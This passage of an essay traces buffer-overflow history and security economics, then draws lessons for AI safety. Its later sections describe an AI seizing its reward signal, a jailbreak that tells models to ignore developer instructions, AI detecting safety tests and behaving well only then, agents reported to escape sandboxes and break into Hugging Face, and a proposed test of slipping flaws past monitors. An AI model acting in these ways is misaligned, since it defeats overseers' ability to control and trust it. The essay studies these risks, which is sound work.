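Multics already had good defences against buffer overflows. Its programmers mostly used PL/I, a language that requires a maximum length for every piece of text and cuts off anything longer. Karger and Schell remark that it takes very hard work to create an overflow in PL/I, or to avoid one in C. The hardware also prevented data from being run as instructions, and memory filled up in a direction that sent most overflows into unused space, away from the note about where to resume. Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics's security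 problems.

### From the Morris worm to Gates's memo

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads by itself, on the internet. One way it got into computers was through a buffer overflow in a Unix program that gave out information about users. Morris meant the worm to infect each computer only once, but a bug made it copy itself hundreds of times. About 10% of American computers on the internet effectively stopped, according to Rhodes (2001) in *Information Security*. Administrators removed the worm from most sites within days. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, recommended creating an interagency group to serve as a focal point for internet security.

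Overflows remained common. In 1996, a hacker writing as Aleph One published instructions for exploiting them in the online magazine *Phrack*. In July 2001, the Code Red worm used an overflow in Microsoft's web server software to infect more than 250,000 systems in nine hours. Rhodes, chief technologist at the same audit office, told Congress that the Defense Department had briefly shut its public websites, and cited an estimate that the Code Red attacks had cost over $2.4 billion. He had also testified after major outbreaks in 1999 and 2000, warning both times that the next attack would probably spread faster and do more damage.

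On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. He wrote that Microsoft had attracted customers by adding features, but should now choose security when it had to choose between the two. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* notes that 7,000 Microsoft programmers were to stop development that February for security training.

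Many observers were sceptical. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), which reprints the memo in full, scoffs at Gates for citing a change to the Outlook email program as a good example. By its account, Microsoft made that simple change only after years of public humiliation. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) argues that Microsoft would have to earn people's trust.

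The sceptics had a point, since a year later the Slammer worm spread through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software. But the memo was more than publicity. In August 2004, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default. On processors that allowed it, the update also blocked many attempts to run data as instructions, as Multics had done three decades before.

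| Date | Event | Time since James Anderson's report |
|---|---|---|
| October 1972 | James Anderson describes the flaw | – |
| November 1988 | The Morris worm exploits an overflow | 16 years |
| November 1996 | Aleph One publishes instructions | 24 years |
| July 2001 | Code Red exploits an overflow | nearly 29 years |
| January 2002 | Gates makes security the top priority | 29 years |
| August 2004 | Windows XP begins to block attempts to run data as instructions | nearly 32 years |

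Williams-King and colleagues report that memory errors, a broader group that includes buffer overflows, still account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Programmers can avoid nearly all of these errors by using a language such as Rust or Go, but many systems still run old C code.

### What people did not know

Some of the people who could have prevented overflows had probably never heard of them. In 2006, a contributor to a security mailing list concluded that overflows were not well known before the Morris worm, even among security specialists. Blue Boar (2006), in *18th anniversary of Internet worm a.k.a. Morris worm*, replied that at least some communities had known about and exploited them by 1972. Both may be right, because someone writing software for a university might not have seen an Air Force report.

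Secrecy made this worse. The Pentagon classified the Ware report even though, according to its preface, it contained nothing unknown to computer experts. Ware's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (2000) says it stayed classified for nine years. Karger and Schell complained in 1974 that managers whose systems had failed a test rarely let anyone publish the details, which delayed a proper solution without deterring skilled attackers. *Buffer Overflows and History* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008) credits Aleph One's article with prompting a variety of new defences. If that is right, other people's caution about discussing the flaw caused some of the delay.

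Ignorance is a poor explanation for what happened later. James Anderson's report was public, and after 1988 anyone who worked in security had heard of the Morris worm. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw behind Code Red a month before the worm's big outbreak, but a great many administrators had not installed it. Some hadn't noticed the fix, and others had presumably put it off.

### Faulty ideas about security

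Karger and Schell attribute one serious mistake to the makers of small computers, who concluded that a machine with a single user needed little security. That was a fair assumption about a computer with no network connection. Once people connected such computers to the internet, strangers could reach them, but by then the manufacturers had based whole product lines on the old assumption. Programmers had a similar excuse for leaving out length checks in the 1970s, when machines were slow and had little memory, but they kept leaving them out long after computers became fast.

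Another mistake was to treat each break-in as a separate problem. Karger and Schell wrote in 1974 that "patches" could not cure a system whose basic design was insecure. They added that testers can show that a system has holes but not that it has none. Nearly three decades later, an analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) similarly said that Microsoft had patched individual programs without reconsidering the architecture that left them open to attack.

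Patching flaws one at a time does little to keep attackers out. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws that would each let an attacker in, and its maker fixes 1,000 of them. If an attacker finds one of the original flaws at random, there is only a 10% chance that the maker has fixed it. It is far better to remove a whole class of flaws at once, as PL/I nearly did with overflows.

*Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has tested and defended software since 2000, gives a more recent example. Every year he reported the same weakness in one organisation's website, and each time its developers wrote a more complicated filter to block the particular attack he had used, without fixing the underlying fault. He adds that the whole industry needed a long time and many examples to learn how to fix that kind of fault properly. So the error was partly an ordinary stage of learning. It is harder to excuse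 in the case of overflows, because Multics had shown how to fix them properly.

### People who weakened security on purpose

Government agencies that deliberately weakened security are a better parallel to deliberate disregard than attackers are. Attackers are the reason we need security, but they don't explain why others neglected it. For most of the 1990s, American export rules kept strong encryption out of much of the software that companies sold abroad. The National Security Agency also found a buffer overflow flaw in Windows and used it for spying for years without telling Microsoft. After someone leaked the agency's code for exploiting the flaw in 2017, the WannaCry worm used it to lock more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

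Officials did this knowingly, for the sake of intelligence, and other people suffered the consequences. But they took advantage of a weakness that already existed. C programmers skipped length checks without any conspiracy to make them do so, and the American military paid for the early research on preventing the attacks that resulted. Deliberate weakening therefore explains why some holes stayed open longer, but not why there were so many.

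### Who paid for insecurity

In 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proposed a more general explanation. His paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argued that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical failings. The people who could prevent the harm often did not suffer it.

His best example is cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had less fraud despite spending less on security. This is close to a natural removal test, because the technology was similar and the main difference was who paid for fraud. But with only a few countries, other differences could have played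 a part. *Economics of Information Security* (2005) adds the example of hospital record systems. The administrators who specified them got good billing features, but the systems did less to protect patients' privacy.

An ordinary computer owner has the same problem on a small scale. *Information Security Economics* cites the economist Hal Varian, who pointed out in 2000 that someone might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping her own hard disk. But a typical virus at that time used her computer to attack the website of a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and she had little reason to spend money on preventing that. The researchers Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution and proposed a market in vulnerability credits, modelled on carbon credits.

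Ross Anderson's second point is that buyers could not tell secure products from insecure ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all programs are secure. A secure program costs $90 to produce and is worth $100 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs $50 and is worth $60. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $80. The makers of secure programs lose $10 on every copy and stop selling them, so only insecure programs remain, at $60, even though buyers would have paid enough to cover the cost of a program they knew was secure.

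This helps to explain a standoff that Karger and Schell describe, in which both sides could have been telling the truth. Vendors said customers would not pay for high security, and customers said no mainstream vendor had ever offered it.

Software companies were also racing to attract customers. People want the program that their colleagues use, and programmers write for the most popular system, so whoever attracts customers first tends to keep them. A company could therefore do well by releasing an insecure product early and improving it later. CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* notes that Microsoft had long maintained that very tight security made software harder to use. A company that chose tighter security over ease of use could have lost the market before its customers learned to value it.

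Gates's memo fits this account well. He told employees that customers would not use Microsoft's new internet services unless they trusted them, so by 2002 insecurity threatened Microsoft's own sales. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) traces the memo to Code Red and other attacks. But the attacks also gave Gates new information about how much damage a flaw could do. As with OpenAI after the breach of Hugging Face, we can't tell how much of the change came from learning and how much from self-interest.

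Incentives of this kind explain the Air Force's decision less well. The 1972 panel estimated that poor computer security might be costing the Air Force $100 million a year, mostly because it needed separate machines for different levels of secrecy. The Air Force itself would have benefited from a solution, but it still cancelled the work in 1976. The officers who controlled the budget may have cared more about their own commands than about savings elsewhere in the service, but a large organisation can also neglect its own interests through bad judgement.

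Society arguably neglected security less than the experts believed. Code Red's estimated cost of $2.4 billion was about 0.02% of American GDP, and cheap, flexible, insecure software brought enormous benefits. If secure design had delayed the personal computer and the internet by several years, the delay might have cost more than the worms did. Nobody can test this, but the argument is reasonable as long as society can recover from the worst failures.

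### Why users ignore security advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that most users who chose weak passwords and clicked through warnings were behaving rationally, although experts have often blamed them. His paper, *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, compares the time it takes to follow security advice with the harm the advice prevents.

Herley imagines an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. The average loss is 360 seconds per user per year, or slightly less than one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than it saves, even if it stops the attack completely.

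Herley makes a similar calculation for phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Experts tell people to check web addresses. If 180 million American internet users each spent one minute a day on this, and their time was worth $14.50 an hour (twice the minimum wage), it would cost about $88 per person and $16 billion in total each year. He puts the direct losses from phishing at around $60 million a year, so following the advice would cost more than 200 times as much as the crime. Banks also refund most victims, so users have even less reason to check.

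The calculation has limits, because phishing losses might be much higher if nobody took any care, and a user who ignores advice can also put others at risk, as in Varian's example. But Herley shows that users' neglect of security isn't good evidence that they are stupid, and that more publicity may not fix it. It is usually better to make products secure without any effort from the user. For example, Honeywell shipped its Multics security improvements to every customer, so application developers had to make their programs work with them. Developers for systems that sold security as an optional extra often didn't know the option existed.

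Herley's reasoning only partly applies to the public's neglect of AI safety. The users he describes ignore advice because their expected loss is tiny. A voter who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing her has a very large expected loss, but studying the subject would hardly reduce it. Company leaders can reduce it, so Herley's reasoning doesn't excuse their neglect.

### The security mindset and its lessons for AI

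Engineers usually ask how to make something work, but security specialists also ask how somebody could make it fail. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this habit the security mindset. When he heard about a liquid that lets owners mark their valuables with a unique code, he thought of painting his own liquid on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page from a website on AI alignment, applies this habit to AI. Its main example is AIXI, a theoretical design for an AI that seeks the highest possible reward signal. Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, imagined that people would control the signal and use it to teach the system good behaviour. One of his students, Nick Hay, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal from its programmers, and that it would be working exactly as specified if it did.

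People are especially bad at finding flaws in their own ideas. Philip Zimmermann, who later created the encryption program PGP, invented a code in college that he thought no government could break. Years later he found it in textbooks as a homework exercise for beginners to break. Arbital concludes that AI researchers should submit their safety schemes to outside experts and assume that their next idea will fail until it has survived a serious attempt to break it.

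Williams-King and colleagues see today's chatbots as a repeat of the overflow problem. An overflow lets an attacker's data act as instructions. A chatbot receives its developer's instructions and the user's text as a single stream, with no firm boundary between them. For 22 months, until July 2024, people could bypass a developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models just by telling the model to ignore them. Williams-King and colleagues say that training a model to resist each new trick is like patching, and they want developers to design safety in from the start.

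They also point to the cost of doing this well. Professional software typically has 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. NASA has spent about $30 million a year, or $75 per line, to get the rate down to 0.01 in a program of 400,000 lines. At that rate the program has about four errors instead of 6,000 to 20,000. NASA accepts the cost because a single error could destroy a mission, but a company racing to release a product probably would not.

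AI developers probably could not copy this approach directly. NASA's programmers can read and check each line of their code, whereas nobody writes a neural network line by line or fully understands how it reaches its answers. *Security Mindset* says that even ordinary software teams rarely come close to formal proof. It predicts that alignment will be much harder than securing software, which the industry has not managed either.

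His most useful evidence for the causes of neglect is that, in his experience, the most reliable predictor of how many security defects an organisation produced was how strongly its leaders supported security, which he equates with incentives. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it, and paying leaders bonuses for low defect rates also helped. He found it hard to teach most engineers the security mindset, but one or two enthusiasts in a team greatly improved the results. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that a company can become much safer without correcting everyone's reasoning, provided its leaders reward the few people who reason well.

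Leaders often had little reason to make security a priority. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, yet its share price soon recovered. *Security Mindset* concludes that regulation and public opinion hardly punish security failures in proportion to the damage, most of which falls on customers. AI developers face the same market failure.

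### How AI safety differs

Security specialists studied how attackers broke into thousands of systems, which let them make later systems a little better. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue that learning from failure in this way stops working once AI becomes superintelligent. People who lose money or privacy in a security breach usually get another chance, but a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave nobody to try again.

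Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts to get past it. A bank that faces 1,000 attempts should expect one to succeed, and can budget for the loss. The chance that the safeguard stops all 1,000 is only 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), which would be far too low if one success meant extinction. The argument that society could tolerate insecure software therefore doesn't apply to an AI capable of killing everyone.

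Yampolskiy and Spellchecker go further and say that every security system eventually fails, so perfect safety is impossible. They base this on a long list of past failures rather than a proof. They also treat the outcome as all or nothing, which many researchers dispute. If early superintelligent systems are only somewhat dangerous, or if several of them keep one another in check, people may still be able to learn from mistakes.

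Computer security protects systems from human attackers, who have limited time and can go to prison, whereas in AI safety the system itself may become the opponent. Arbital points out, though, that a well-designed AI would not be an adversary. Security analysts run suspicious programs inside a simulated computer to see what they do, but some malicious programs check for signs of simulation and do nothing harmful if they find any. A capable AI might similarly detect a safety test and behave well during it.

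These differences mostly suggest that neglect of AI safety is more dangerous than neglect of computer security was, but in other respects the comparison may be too pessimistic. The leaders of the main AI companies warned publicly of extinction before any such disaster, whereas Gates made security his top priority only after years of damaging attacks. An AI company's leaders would also die in the worst catastrophe, while the managers of TJX did not share their customers' losses. And today's researchers can look back on the mistakes made in computer security, while the designers of the first personal computers had no such mistakes to study.

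### Whether AI safety has its own demonstrations

Some critics say AI safety researchers have adopted the security mindset without its discipline. Security researchers often take a claimed flaw seriously only when there is a working attack, called a proof of concept. Critics cite Meltdown, a flaw in Intel's processors that researchers revealed in 2018 together with a program that could steal passwords. Specialists worried much less about Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips, because the known attacks were slow and awkward. On this view, someone who imagines how an AI might take over has found only a possibility, and most such possibilities come to nothing. People also tend to remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest, which makes pessimists look wiser than they are.

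This is a fair standard for anyone who claims that a particular system will fail in a particular way. It is less fair when a developer claims that a system is safe, because then the developer should supply the evidence. Security specialists don't always wait for a working attack. Firefox's makers treat some crashes as security flaws because thousands of earlier attacks began with similar ones. By 2006, cryptographers were holding conferences on codes that could resist quantum computers, though the largest number anyone had factored with the relevant quantum method was 15.

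The critics can reply that Firefox's developers had a long record of similar flaws, and the cryptographers had a mathematical proof that a large quantum computer would break common encryption methods. AI safety researchers have had no such record or proof for the claim that a superintelligent AI would turn against people. They have relied on theoretical arguments, analogies and small experiments, often in artificial settings.

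The incidents of 2026 partly fill the gap. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they showed that AI systems can escape containment and harm outsiders without anyone telling them to. Safety researchers had warned about both dangers, and the break-in is a proof of concept that happened at a real company rather than in an invented scenario. It does not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, or that they would have defeated a determined effort to shut them down. They were trying to finish the task they had been given, and LeCun's explanation, that the sandboxes were badly made, accounts for much of what happened.

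Like the breach, the Morris worm was an experiment that got out of hand and did damage that people could repair. It proved that buffer overflows were dangerous, yet they were still common when Code Red spread 13 years later. Software makers knew of the danger but had little to gain by acting on it until customers began to lose trust.

No one can safely demonstrate a complete takeover by AI, so anyone who insists on that proof will get it too late. Researchers can still demonstrate the separate steps, much as Karger and Schell did when they showed that Honeywell would deliver their trap door without noticing it. They did not need to steal any Pentagon secrets to show this. In an equivalent test for AI, researchers would have a model try to slip a harmless flaw past its developer's own reviewers and monitors, then publish how long it took anyone to find it.
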